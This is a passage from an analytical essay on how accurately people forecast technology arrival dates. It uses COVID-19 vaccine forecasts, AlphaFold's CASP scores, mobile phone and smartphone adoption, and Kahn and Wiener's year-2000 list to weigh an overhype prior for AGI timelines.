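In June 2020 the pooled median for the first approval in the US or the European Union, including emergency approval, was May 2021. The FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020, near the early end of the pool's 80% range, which started in November 2020. The forecasts for nearby milestones were further off. The pooled forecast gave only a 12% chance that a vaccine would be shown to be at least 70% effective by 10 December, and the median date for that result was August 2021. It also gave only a 10% chance that an approved vaccine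 would reach more than 100,000 people by the end of 2020, but the US passed that number within weeks of the authorisation. Participants also underestimated how well the vaccine would work. In August their median forecast for the efficacy of a vaccine with emergency authorisation was 50%, while the Pfizer vaccine's efficacy was 95%.

Forecasts on one question in the same surveys were about right. In August and September, McAndrew and his colleagues also asked when the FDA would approve a vaccine through its standard process, which requires longer follow-up. The pooled medians were July and October 2021. The FDA gave the Pfizer vaccine full approval on 23 August 2021.

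The table compares all these forecasts with what happened. Where a forecast names a single month, the calculation uses the middle of that month.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Median forecast | Outcome | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Businessweek, reporting Good Judgment | 18 May 2020 | US doses for 25 million people | April 2022 or later | Early February 2021 | Under 0.4 |
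| Good Judgment | 25 May 2020 | US doses for 25 million people | About January 2022 | Early February 2021 | 0.4 |
| Kane and colleagues | Late June 2020 | Large trial reports | March 2021 | 9 November 2020 | 0.5 |
| Kane and colleagues | Late June 2020 | Vaccine for people at high risk | March or April 2021 | 14 December 2020 | 0.6 |
| Kane and colleagues | Late June 2020 | Vaccine for the public | September or October 2021 | 19 April 2021 | 0.6 |
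| McAndrew and colleagues | June 2020 | First US or EU approval | May 2021 | 11 December 2020 | 0.5 |
| McAndrew and colleagues | July 2020 | First US or EU approval | April 2021 | 11 December 2020 | 0.5 |
| McAndrew and colleagues | August 2020 | US emergency authorisation | February 2021 | 11 December 2020 | 0.6 |
| McAndrew and colleagues | September 2020 | US emergency authorisation | January 2021 | 11 December 2020 | 0.7 |
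| McAndrew and colleagues | August 2020 | Full US approval | July 2021 | 23 August 2021 | 1.1 |
| McAndrew and colleagues | September 2020 | Full US approval | October 2021 | 23 August 2021 | 0.9 |

The eleven rows all describe the same vaccine programme, so they count as one early arrival. Three separate groups made the same mistake about it, so the error was not specific to one company or one way of asking. But the groups read the same news and knew the same history, which could easily have led them to the same mistake.

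### The dates that officials gave

The vaccines' promoters were the US government and the companies it was paying. In early March 2020 Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease scientist, said a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. He was still saying one or two years on 12 May, according to a list of events in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. Kane and colleagues noted that by the summer officials were talking about early 2021.

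Fauci's range, counted from March 2020, was March to September 2021. The FDA authorised a vaccine for emergency use after nine months, earlier than he had forecast, and vaccination opened to all American adults after thirteen and a half months, within his range. Whether the vaccine arrived early therefore depends on which of these counts as arrival. The officials' forecasts were closer than those of the superforecasters, who had been more pessimistic.

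They forecast the next step, vaccinating people, less accurately. In December 2020 General Gustave Perna, who ran distribution for Operation Warp Speed, the government's vaccine programme, confirmed a plan to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year and another 30 million in January, Bay News 9 (2020) reported. Within weeks the programme's chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, conceded that the December target was "unlikely to be met", according to Medical Xpress (2020). The country reached 20 million first doses in late January, which gives a timing ratio of nearly 2. On 31 January, when the plan called for 50 million, Reuters reported that 25.2 million people had received at least one dose.

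The case therefore resembles powered flight, which arrived earlier than sceptics forecast but no earlier than its builders forecast. Even in the fastest vaccine programme in history, the officials in charge were too optimistic about mass use when forecasting only a few weeks ahead. But adding several years to their dates, as the argument from past hype might suggest, would have produced a much larger error.

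### The base rate and what broke it

The forecasters who were too pessimistic had good historical grounds for their forecasts. New vaccines usually took 15 to 20 years, according to *Developing a SARS-CoV-2 vaccine at warp speed*, a July 2020 article in *JAMA*. The fastest had been the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s.

The superforecasters had already adjusted from this base rate. On 25 May they gave a 63% chance of mass distribution by March 2022, just over two years after scientists identified the virus, so they thought a vaccine would probably take about half as long as the record set by the mumps vaccine. Their mistake was to adjust too little, which is harder to avoid than ignoring the special features of a case altogether.

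Most of the 15 to 20 years that a vaccine usually takes is spent waiting. A developer designs a vaccine, tests it on animals, and then runs three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 looks for an immune response in hundreds, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease in thousands or tens of thousands. The developer then applies for approval and pays for large-scale manufacture. Companies take these steps one at a time because most candidates fail, and they don't want to pay for a factory before they know the vaccine works. *Barriers Influencing Vaccine Development Timelines* reports that specialists ranked poor financial return as the biggest obstacle to vaccine development in general. A base rate built from past vaccines therefore mostly measures how long development takes when money is short and nobody is in a hurry.

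Several things were different in 2020:

- **Earlier research on coronaviruses.** After the SARS outbreak of 2002 and the MERS outbreak of 2012, researchers had learned that a vaccine should target the spike, the protein that a coronavirus uses to enter cells. They had also found two small changes that hold the spike in the right shape. When Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. It gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March.
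- **Overlapping trials.** Developers prepared and began later phases before they had finished the earlier ones. Moderna started its phase 3 trial on 27 July, little more than four months after that first dose.
- **Manufacture before approval.** Companies made doses while the trials were still running, as Live Science reported of Operation Warp Speed's leading candidates. This mattered a great deal for Good Judgment's question, which asked about doses distributed. About three million doses of the Pfizer vaccine shipped in the first week.
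- **Public purchase commitments.** The US government ordered enough Pfizer and Moderna vaccine for 100 million people before the FDA had authorised either, according to Fortune (2020). With the buyer already committed, a company risked much less by hurrying.
- **Fast review.** Emergency reviews by the US and European regulators took 21 days on average, according to *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment of COVID-19 Vaccines Using the Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*.

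The last cause was the pandemic itself. A phase 3 trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill to compare the vaccinated group with the group that received a placebo. Pfizer needed about 160 cases among roughly 43,000 volunteers. Suppose that 20,000 people receive the placebo and 0.4% of them fall ill each month. That is 80 cases a month, so the trial takes two months even if the vaccine prevents every case in the other group. If the disease is ten times rarer, the same trial takes twenty months. Infections surged in the US that autumn, and by mid-November Pfizer had 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group and eight among the vaccinated. (The rate among the vaccinated was about one twentieth of the rate in the placebo group, hence the 95% efficacy.)

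The number of candidates also mattered, because only one or two had to succeed quickly. The historical figures describe how long a typical vaccine takes, but the question was when the first of many would succeed. If six candidates each have a 40% chance, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. The true figure was lower, because most of the leading candidates targeted the same spike protein and could have failed for the same reason. Still, a forecaster who applied the odds of one vaccine to the whole field would have been far too pessimistic.

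### What forecasters could have known in May 2020

Saloni Dattani, a researcher and forecaster who had expected a fast vaccine, argued in UnHerd (2020) that there had been good reasons for optimism since the spring. Most patients cleared the virus, which suggested that a vaccine could train the immune system to do the same. The virus mutated slowly, and vaccines against other coronaviruses already existed for animals. Developers had unprecedented funding and were running trial phases in parallel. All of this was public in May, as was the research on the spike protein.

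Forecasters could not know whether the vaccines would work, or whether they would be safe in tens of thousands of people. No regulator had approved a medicine based on messenger RNA (mRNA), the technology that Pfizer and Moderna were using. As late as July, McAndrew and colleagues' participants expected mRNA and DNA vaccines to work less well than two older types. The trials could also have lasted a year or more if infections had fallen low enough in the countries running them. This was a serious possibility, because lockdowns had sharply reduced infections in much of Europe by late spring.

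These unknowns limited how confident a good forecast could have been. Suppose that in May a forecaster gave a 70% chance that one of the leading vaccines would work, a 60% chance that its trial would then finish by the end of the year, and a 60% chance that the FDA would then authorise it and companies would deliver 50 million doses by the end of March. These probabilities multiply to about 25%. The inputs are invented but hardly pessimistic, and the result is still well below 50%. The superforecasters' 9% looks too low by a factor of two or three, but not absurd.

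Dattani says she told friends in May that vaccines would probably have emergency authorisation by the end of the year. This is a recollection, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded at the time. Her account of August is more impressive. She says she gave detailed reasons then for expecting enough doses for 25 million Americans around February 2021, which is when they became available. By August, though, two of the main uncertainties were shrinking.

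### How the forecasts changed

Dattani reports that the superforecasters' probability of large-scale distribution by April 2021 rose from 5% in May to 70% by September and 98% by December. (Her May figure is perhaps from an earlier day in the month than Bloomberg Businessweek's 9%.) The forecasts first changed between 18 and 25 May, when the probability of a wait until April 2022 or longer fell from 51% to 37%. Moderna's announcement on 18 May of encouraging results from its first human trial could have caused the shift, as could the US government's deal with AstraZeneca for another vaccine on 21 May.

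Most of the rise came before anyone knew that a vaccine worked. Pfizer announced its result on 9 November, by which time the superforecasters had been at about 70% for perhaps two months. Over the summer they had learned that the early trials looked promising and that the virus was still spreading where the large trials were under way. The median forecast of McAndrew and colleagues' participants also moved earlier, from May 2021 in the June survey to January 2021 in the September one. The date of a forecast mattered a lot on Metaculus too. Users' median for the ten-millionth vaccination was 8 September 2021 on *When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus (Covid-19)*, while the last median on a similar question, *When will 10M people be administered a SARS-CoV-2 vaccine candidate* (2020), was 2 February 2021. Metaculus resolved both questions as 30 January 2021.

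Dattani asks whether the superforecasters should have allowed for the summer's good news in May, if that news was likely. They should have, and we can check whether they did by looking at how far their forecast rose. When a well-calibrated forecaster reaches 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. If she started at 9%, the cases in which she reaches 70% and the event then happens can make up at most 9% of all cases. Her chance of ever rising from 9% to 70% is therefore at most 0.09 ÷ 0.70, or about 13%. A rise this large should be rare, so it suggests that the starting figure was too low, though one case can't prove it.

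Dattani suspects that the forecasters anchored on how long vaccines take in normal times and trusted experts who were trying to keep public expectations low. McAndrew and colleagues also suggest that, with so little data on pandemics, their participants relied on the history of vaccines that went through the standard process. Both explanations fit the errors, since the participants predicted emergency authorisation, which had little history, far too late but were about right on full approval.

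Still, the superforecasters corrected a serious mistake in about four months, early enough to help anyone planning the distribution of doses. They could do so because anyone could find out which trials had started, how many volunteers they needed and roughly when they would report. When a technology has no such timetable, forecasters whose outside view starts too pessimistic may take much longer to correct it.

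### Thirty years of mRNA research

The forecasts above all count time from 2020, but mRNA medicine as a whole took about three decades to develop. An mRNA molecule carries instructions that a cell follows to make a protein. In 1990 Jon Wolff and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin injected mRNA into the muscles of mice and showed that the muscle cells made the encoded protein. This meant that, in principle, doctors could have a patient's own body produce a medicine or the target for a vaccine.

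In practice the molecule broke down quickly, did not enter cells easily, and provoked inflammation. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed in 2005 that changing one of its chemical building blocks greatly reduced the inflammation, and they later shared a Nobel Prize for this work. Other researchers spent years developing tiny fat particles to protect RNA and carry it into cells. In 2018 the FDA approved the first medicine to use such particles, a treatment for a rare nerve disease. BioNTech was founded in 2008 and Moderna in 2010, and neither had an approved product when the pandemic began.

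Without a dated forecast from the 1990s, we can't calculate a timing ratio. But anyone who saw the mouse experiments and expected mRNA medicines within ten years, or even twenty, was too optimistic. Applying the overhype prior would have improved that forecast in 1990 but made a forecast in May 2020 worse, because by then the slow discoveries were finished and the remaining work was testing and manufacture, which money could speed up. Anyone who uses the vaccines as a precedent for early AGI has to argue that AI research has reached a similar stage.

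## Protein structure prediction and smartphone adoption against their trends

Hardly anyone published a dated forecast for AlphaFold, and the most famous forecast about phones is hard to trace. But both cases have measurements that flight and nuclear energy lack. Researchers have scored computer predictions of protein structure every two years since 1994, and the American mobile phone industry has counted its customers since the 1980s. A technology with such a record can be early by its own trend, meaning that it reached some level before an extension of its past figures would have. This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it does require choosing which past figures to extend.

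### How CASP scores a prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years. For about half a century, biologists had wanted a program that could predict the shape from the order alone.

CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) tests how accurately researchers can predict the shapes of proteins. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes other laboratories have just measured but not published, or are about to measure. Entrants receive only the order of the amino acids. They usually have three weeks to send in a predicted shape, or 72 hours if they enter an automatic server. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements, without knowing who made each prediction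 (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Entrants can't look up the answers or pick favourable proteins, so a high score is hard to get by luck or selective reporting.

The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. An assessor lays the predicted shape over the measured one and checks the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* gives the definition, which comes to this:

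GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁ is the percentage of those atoms that lie within 1 ångström of their measured positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom.) If a program puts 40% of the atoms within 1 ångström, 65% within 2, 85% within 4 and 98% within 8, its score is 288 ÷ 4, or 72.

A random guess typically scores between 20 and 30. Above about 50, the predicted chain usually has the right overall fold, and above about 75, many of the fine details are right too. Laboratory measurements also contain errors, so a prediction that scores above 90 is about as accurate as an experiment. A ten-point gain therefore represents different achievements at different points on the scale, which matters when fitting a straight line to the scores.

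### How far AlphaFold was ahead of the trend

According to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, the best overall median score rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 by 2002. It then stagnated. Those medians include easy proteins, for which a program can start from the known shape of a close relative. On the hardest proteins, which have no known relative to copy, the best score rose from around 40 in 2016 to just under 60 at CASP13 in 2018, when the AI company DeepMind first entered with AlphaFold.

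At CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind entered a redesigned program, AlphaFold2. Its median score was 92.4 across all the proteins and 87.0 on the hardest ones. AIhub's *alphafold advances protein folding research* (2020) lists both scores alongside the earlier 40 and 60, but only the 87.0 is comparable with those earlier scores.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who competed at CASP13, estimated how unusual the 2018 result was. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) he calculated that the best score had risen about 1.8 times as much as it had in the average round between 2012 and 2016. The blogger automatic-ally (2018), in *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, reads his figures as a rise from 40 to about 58. That gives the usual gain:

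(58 − 40) ÷ 1.8 = 10 points per round

The table extends three trends for the hardest proteins and compares them with the actual scores.

| Year | Actual best score | Gain of 10 a round from 2016 | Gain of 10 a round from 2018 | Gain of 18 a round from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 40 | – | – |
| 2018 | 58 | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| 2020 | 87 | 60 | 68 | 76 |
| 2022 | – | 70 | 78 | 94 |
| 2024 | – | 80 | 88 | – |
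| 2026 | – | 90 | – | – |

At the usual gain, a forecaster in 2016 would have expected a score of 87 only at the 2026 round, six years after AlphaFold2 achieved it. A forecaster in 2018 would have said 2024, or 2022 if she assumed that DeepMind would repeat its first jump. If these years stand in for forecast dates, the timing ratios are 0.4, 0.33 and 0.5. They are close to the ratios for the COVID-19 vaccines, though here nobody had to make a forecast for the calculation to work. (AlQuraishi's scores are means and the 87.0 is a median, so the comparison is approximate. A few bad predictions lower a mean more than a median.)

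The usual gain of 10 points is unreliable because it averages only two gains, which AlQuraishi's account suggests were very different. He says the best score barely moved in 2014, while the rise in 2016 was about as large in absolute terms as AlphaFold's in 2018. Someone who expected later rounds to match the 2016 rise would have found the 2018 result on trend and the 2020 result one round early. Extrapolating from the whole history would have been far more pessimistic. The overall median rose about 13 points in the 22 years to 2016, or 0.6 points a year. At that rate, it would have taken another 55 years, until the early 2070s, to reach 92.4.

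AlphaFold2 arrived ahead of all these trends, by between two years and half a century. Two years is probably an underestimate, because the last points are harder to gain than a straight line implies. AlQuraishi expected the step from a roughly correct shape to a fully detailed one to take longer than the step before it.

Forecasters could have learned more from a less famous measure, the accuracy of predicted contacts between amino acids. Before predicting a protein's shape, most programs predicted which pairs of amino acids touch by comparing the same protein in many species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close together. For years only about 20% of these predicted contacts were right. The figure rose to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, as Kryshtafovych and colleagues report. The 2016 figure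 gave forecasters good reason to expect better shape predictions soon, but no particular reason to expect a score of 87 by 2020.

AlQuraishi also had an explanation for the size of the 2018 jump. One academic group, led by Jinbo Xu, had begun predicting the distances between amino acids rather than just whether they touched, but it used a fairly basic method to turn the distances into a shape. Another, led by Yang Zhang, had a sophisticated folding program but still used contacts. The groups were competing and working largely in secret, so neither benefited from the other's improvement. AlphaFold predicted a probability for every distance and turned these into a smooth function whose lowest point gave the shape. In AlQuraishi's view, this achieved in one round what the two groups would otherwise have achieved by the next by combining their improvements.

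DeepMind made bigger changes for 2020. Earlier programs reduced the related proteins to statistics about pairs of positions before making a prediction. AlphaFold2 kept the full sequences and used each rough prediction to select which sequences to use for the next one. DeepMind also trained the whole program together, from sequences to finished shape, so training adjusted every part to improve the final prediction.

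The other entrants stayed close to the old trend, even though DeepMind had explained its 2018 method in enough detail for many groups to copy. On the hardest proteins, the next-best score in 2020 was roughly 62, about 25 points below AlphaFold2's. The old trend of ten points a round, extended from 2016, would have given 60. It therefore predicted the progress of academic groups well, but not that of a large, well-funded newcomer. A forecaster extending the trend in 2016 would have needed to allow for such a newcomer when DeepMind was only just starting work on proteins.

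### What people had forecast before 2020

AlQuraishi's 2018 essay contains the clearest dated forecast. He wrote that if progress continued at AlphaFold's pace, the general shape of proteins might count as a solved problem in two CASP rounds, or four years, with a mean score of about 85. But he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas. AlphaFold2 reached roughly that level in two years, a timing ratio of 0.5. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) also gave four years or so for the same 85% level, but it appears to follow AlQuraishi, so it doesn't count as a second opinion.

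He also thought that some colleagues had left the 2018 meeting a little too optimistic. He argued that the gain from DeepMind's engineering might have been a one-time benefit of the company's entry into the field. This is close to the argument from past hype, since a careful expert was marking down the expectations that followed a famous company's striking and heavily publicized result. He did so again in November 2020, when he heard, days before the announcement, that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved. He assumed that it had scored about 80, which was too low.

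AlQuraishi's other expectations are recollections. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he writes that in 2018 he had expected scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s. If "late 2020s" means 2028, the ratio would be 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2, but he admits that he never wrote this down. His recollection is more believable than Wilbur Wright's because it came two years after the expectation instead of seven, and because it made him look worse. He was correcting some people on Twitter who were crediting him with predicting the result.

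When the result came out, the structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said it had occurred decades before many people in the field would have predicted. His remark is good evidence that specialists were surprised, but it describes what people would have predicted if asked and includes no forecast that anyone could score.

A belief about method is better documented. CASP added a separate contest in 2008 for improving rough predictions, on the assumption that programs learning from known proteins would hit a limit and that only simulating the physics of the atoms would give accurate detail. In their overview of the 2020 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) conclude that this assumption now looks wrong. AlQuraishi says he too might have thought physical simulation necessary. Newcomb had made a similar mistake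 about flight when he decided that a discovery, either a new metal or a new force, had to come before a flying machine could be built.

Forecasting sites add little evidence. Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) covered the 2022 round, and users gave Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, a 90% chance of winning. DeepMind didn't enter, and the question resolved as No. The same page shows a 99% chance of a breakthrough in protein structure prediction before 2031, but that figure dates from after the 2022 round, so it doesn't show what users expected before AlphaFold2.

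The only evidence that AlphaFold beat recorded forecasts is therefore one conditional extrapolation by one well-qualified expert. The evidence that it beat the trend is much stronger. DeepMind had no well-known public target date for the program, so the case can't show whether promoters' dates are usually too early. But AlphaFold is an AI system, so its early arrival partly answers zabuni's complaint that AI has always been slower than its enthusiasts claimed.

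### What AlphaFold solved

When AlphaFold2's score came out, the CASP organisers at first wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, tested the program further on a protein from an ancient group of microbes. His laboratory had tried for about ten years to work out the protein's shape from X-ray measurements, and with AlphaFold2's prediction it succeeded within half an hour. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) describe the program's predictions as often essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures.

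About two thirds of the 96 targets in 2020 had predictions as accurate as an experiment. Other groups' predictions were better than AlphaFold2's on only four targets. AlphaFold2 also had few bad failures, with five scores below 70 among 93 predictions by AlQuraishi's count. Two of those were for proteins measured by a method suited to flexible molecules, which may not have one fixed shape, and the other three were for parts of larger assemblies. CASP announced that an AI program had solved the challenge, and DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) calls the program a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge.

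AlphaFold2 solved the shape of a single protein chain. Most proteins work in groups or attached to other molecules, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only small progress on those complexes in 2020. AlphaFold2 also needed related sequences to compare, gave little information about how proteins change shape as they work, and didn't explain how a chain physically folds. AlQuraishi argued that most of these gaps had become engineering problems, meaning that competent specialists now knew what they would have to do. He made an exception for the folding process, which he thought might take 5 years or 100 to explain. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, partly supports his view on complexes. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, although less reliably than it predicts single chains.

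The date of arrival depends on how much accuracy a forecaster requires. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say the 2018 scores were already high enough to count as solving the problem, as classically defined, for most targets, because a score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. AlQuraishi looked at the same results in 2018 and said the problem wasn't solved, because he wanted a score of about 85. By the classical definition, the technology arrived in 2018, at most slightly ahead of trend. It was clearly early only by the stricter standard of near-experimental accuracy.

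In July 2022 DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted shapes for nearly all catalogued proteins, and researchers use them widely to plan experiments and look for drug targets. But by early 2026 regulators had approved no medicine publicly credited to an AlphaFold prediction. This isn't surprising, because a new drug usually takes ten years or more to go from first idea to approval, and knowing a protein's shape removes only one early obstacle. Chemists still have to find a molecule that binds to the protein, reaches the right tissue and isn't toxic, and then doctors have to test it.

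Demis Hassabis runs both DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs with AI. In January 2025 he said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later he had moved the date to the end of 2026. If the first trial begins then, the wait will be about twice as long as he first forecast. Protein structure prediction, the best-known early arrival in AI, has thus been followed by an ordinary delay at the next stage of the same work, with the same person in charge.

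### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

The most quoted phone forecast is about ordinary mobile phones, which reached the market two decades before smartphones became popular. In the usual version, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in about 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000. The industry counted about 109 million at the end of that year, more than 120 times as many.

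The best-known early source is *Cutting the cord*, an October 1999 article in *The Economist*. It says that AT&T asked McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones would be in use worldwide at the turn of the century, so the restriction to the United States may have been added later. McKinsey's report isn't public, so readers can't check what the consultants assumed, whether they gave a range, or whether 900,000 was their main estimate. Like Wilbur Wright's fifty-year forecast, the number became known long after the event, and people repeated it because it was wrong.

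Suppose the forecast was real and concerned the United States, which passed 900,000 subscribers in mid-1987. The timing ratio is then about 7 ÷ 20, or 0.35, if McKinsey made the forecast in 1980, and about 4 ÷ 17, or 0.24, if it was made in 1983. If the forecast was about the whole world, the threshold was passed even sooner. The error looks far smaller in years than as a factor of 120, because subscriptions were multiplying so quickly that a forecast wrong by a decade or so could miss almost the entire market.

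*The Economist* says the consultants pointed to heavy handsets, batteries that kept running out, patchy coverage and very expensive calls. They were right about all of these. The first handheld phone on sale in the US, in 1983, weighed nearly two pounds, cost almost $4,000 and allowed about half an hour of talking. Their mistake was to treat these problems as permanent, much as Yudkowsky thinks Rutherford judged atomic energy by the laborious methods of 1933. But McKinsey was forecasting demand for something engineers had already built, so we can learn from its error how badly experts predict sales, but hardly anything about how well they predict inventions.

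### Smartphones from 1994 to 2013

Smartphones took much longer to become popular than their enthusiasts expected. In 1988 Stewart Brand published a book about the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and *Timing Technology* notes how often the lab's researchers imagined a pocket-sized computer. General Magic, founded soon afterwards, had almost the same idea of small networked devices with touchscreens. IBM's Simon, usually considered the first smartphone, went on sale in 1994 with a touchscreen and email. It sold about 50,000 units and was off the market within a year.

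In 2000 European phone companies expected people to start using the internet on their phones soon. They paid about £22 billion for British licences to run faster networks and about €50 billion for German ones, and several later wrote off much of what they had spent. The observer who expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 was therefore not alone in his optimism. His forecast has no recorded starting date, but the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait is certainly above 1. If he made the forecast in mid-2001 and the take-off came with Apple's iPhone in June 2007, for example, he waited six years instead of three, a ratio of 2.

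Smartphone adoption rose quickly after 2007. The research firm Gartner counted about 122 million smartphones sold worldwide in 2007, roughly one in nine phones sold, and about 968 million in 2013, more than half. The Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in May 2011, 46% in February 2012 and 56% in May 2013, the first majority in its surveys.

Whether smartphone adoption was fast depends on the starting point. It took six years from the first iPhone for most Americans to own a smartphone, but 19 years from the Simon, the first smartphone. Ordinary mobile phones took about 17 years to go from the first American commercial service in 1983 to one phone for every two adults. Measured from the first product, smartphones spread no faster than mobile phones had. They seem faster because people usually start counting in 2007 and leave out the earlier years of disappointing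 products.

Several smartphone forecasts made between 2007 and 2010 are precise enough to score. When Steve Jobs announced the iPhone on 9 January 2007, he aimed to sell 10 million in 2008, about 1% of the market. Apple said on 21 October 2008 that it had already reached that target. In March 2010 the research firm Nielsen expected smartphones to outnumber simpler phones in the US by the end of 2011, but by its own figures this happened in March 2012. In April 2010 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that smartphones would outsell personal computers worldwide in 2012, and they did so in 2011.

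| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast date | Outcome | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs | January 2007 | 10 million iPhones sold in 2008 | End of 2008 | By 21 October 2008 | 0.9 |
| Nielsen | March 2010 | Most US mobile phones are smartphones | End of 2011 | March 2012 | 1.1 |
| Morgan Stanley | April 2010 | Smartphones outsell personal computers | 2012 | 2011 | 0.55 |

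These are only a few well-known forecasts, so their average wouldn't mean much. But they show that close observers of the market in 2010 could predict its next two years fairly well, and that their errors went both ways. The worst misjudgement after the iPhone's announcement came from Steve Ballmer, the head of Microsoft, who had a competing product to sell. In April 2007 he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get a significant share of the market, and suggested that Apple might get 2% or 3%. By 2013 about one phone in twelve sold worldwide was an iPhone. Ballmer gave no date, so, as with Kelvin, nobody can measure how far off his timing was.

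Smartphone adoption also grew after 2007 for reasons that wouldn't apply to a brand-new invention. Most American adults already had a mobile phone and a monthly contract. Many replaced their handset every couple of years, and phone companies often paid part of the price of the new one. The faster networks that had disappointed investors at the start of the decade were now in place. So people could switch by choosing a smartphone the next time they replaced their phone, without changing any other habit.

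The timing of smartphone adoption was hard to predict even with a good product and rising sales. In 2013, the observer who had been wrong about 2004 complained that Apple was moving slowly in China and India. He said he could draw lines on a graph but didn't know what the constraints were, and suspected that shops and phone networks mattered most. Past sales don't show whether a distributor will refuse to stock the phone.

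Smartphones are therefore a poor precedent for the date of an invention. Engineers had been making them for over a decade by 2007, but it was still uncertain when somebody would make one that millions of people wanted. Smartphones are more relevant to forecasts that require AGI to be in wide use, such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for 2043, because those forecasts must include time for adoption after the first working system. Smartphone adoption took about six years in one rich country, starting from a product that people already liked and networks that already worked. A technology that required new infrastructure or regulations would probably take longer.

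## How often technologies arrive early in large sets of scored forecasts

We can't use the famous cases to estimate how often technologies arrive early, because writers picked them for how they turned out. Several researchers have instead checked every forecast in whole sets of old ones. Most report a hit rate, the percentage of forecasts that came true. A low hit rate alone doesn't support the prior that technologies are overhyped, because a forecast can fail when a technology arrives much sooner than predicted as well as when it arrives late or never. To count early arrivals, we need to know whether the technology in each failed forecast came early or late, and most scoring methods don't record that.

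### Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the scale in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The top grades were "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, and "Okay", for a good one. Below them came "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of "Okay" or better, the standard for counting as accurate.

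About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright thinks forecasters did better in computing and communication because capability was already rising steadily and cost falling in 1967, so they could extend those trends.

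All 100 forecasts had the same deadline, so every miss was a technology that came late or never came. Albright estimates that more than 55 to 60% of the listed innovations did not occur in the twentieth century. The successes are less informative, because the scale had no grade for "earlier than expected" and "by 2000" is a deadline rather than a best guess at a date. Someone who is 90% sure that a technology will exist by 2000 expects it to come well before then, so its arrival in 1990 wouldn't show that the forecast was too pessimistic.

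How badly the list failed depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, but it isn't obvious that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen. Muehlhauser argues that they did, using another list in the same book. It contains 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If those 25 were less likely than the main 100, each of the 100 must have had a probability above 83%. With 45% coming true, Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. (They also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to square with a list of very likely innovations.)

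This is good evidence for the overhype prior, and it comes from professional futurists rather than people selling a product. But the list was a poor place to look for early arrivals, because Albright scored only the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener expected. Their book also named ten radical possibilities that they did not believe would happen by 2000. If one of those had happened, it would have been a clear early arrival.

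### Scoring the date as well as the event

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon affected accuracy. The data originated in work for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, including a 2012 study by Carie Mullins that New Space Economy describes in *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

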